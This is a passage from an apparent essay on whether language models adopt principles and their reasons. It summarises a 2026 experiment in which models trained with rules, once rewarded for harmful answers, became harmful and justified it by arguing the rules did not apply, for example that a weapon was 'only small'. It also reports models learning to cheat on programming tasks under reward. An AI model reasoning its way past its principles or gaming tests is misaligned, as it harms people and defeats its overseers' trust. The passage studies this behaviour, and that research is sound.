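A second experiment tested whether the reasons for a rule matter under this kind of pressure. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights five rules, including to avoid harm and never to cheat on a test. One version of the rules gave no reasons, another gave the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to American interests. When asked about their choices, the models taught with reasons gave the ones they had learned.

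Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that came in a particular format. The model without rules went from 8% harmful answers to 82% in 60 rounds. The models with rules had reached 60% by then, and after 120 rounds they were about as harmful as the model without them. The reasons made little difference. A model that had learned the other rules but not the one about harm became harmful about as slowly as the models that had learned it, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

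The models could still recall their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they produced arguments that the rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was only small. The model without the rules did this 34% of the time. It looks as if the reward determined the conclusion and the reasoning adapted to fit it. Mercier and Sperber describe people defending their own views in much the same way.

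Some effects survived a different kind of training that rewarded cheating in programming. Afterward, the models with rules still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple written tasks. Opposing rewards mainly changed the behavior they targeted.

These results don't flatly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Their examples also showed an AI reasoning through particular cases, while Khursheed and colleagues varied only the general justification for the rules. National interest is an odd reason to avoid harm, and a better reason might have kept the model following the rules for longer. Khursheed and colleagues also used a single small model and trained it only once on each version of the rules. Most likely, reasons help a model extend a principle to new cases but do little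 to stop it from learning to break the principle when training rewards that.

Principles in a prompt come closer to adoption, because the model's weights stay the same. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads some principles, answers, criticises its own answer and revises it. Without further training, the method made models follow the principles better, including ones quite unlike those in their original training, and made serious violations rarer. The principle in the prompt explains the change, much as Carrie's new rule explained how she began to use "or". As the adoption problem suggests, the model must already be able to apply a general statement to a case.

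But a model can obey whatever principles it reads without being convinced by them. To show that it follows a principle because it finds the reasons good, researchers would have to give it bad principles with bad reasons and see whether it declines them. The experiments in *Reflect* measured how well models conform to principles, which doesn't show whether the models were convinced.

Developers may not always want models to be open to persuasion. Askell and colleagues want Claude to use its judgement in most matters, but not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even if it is confident in an argument for doing so. They explain that training is imperfect, and that a model's values could be wrong without its knowing. They hope Claude will agree with these reasons, but they want it to act the same way if it doesn't.
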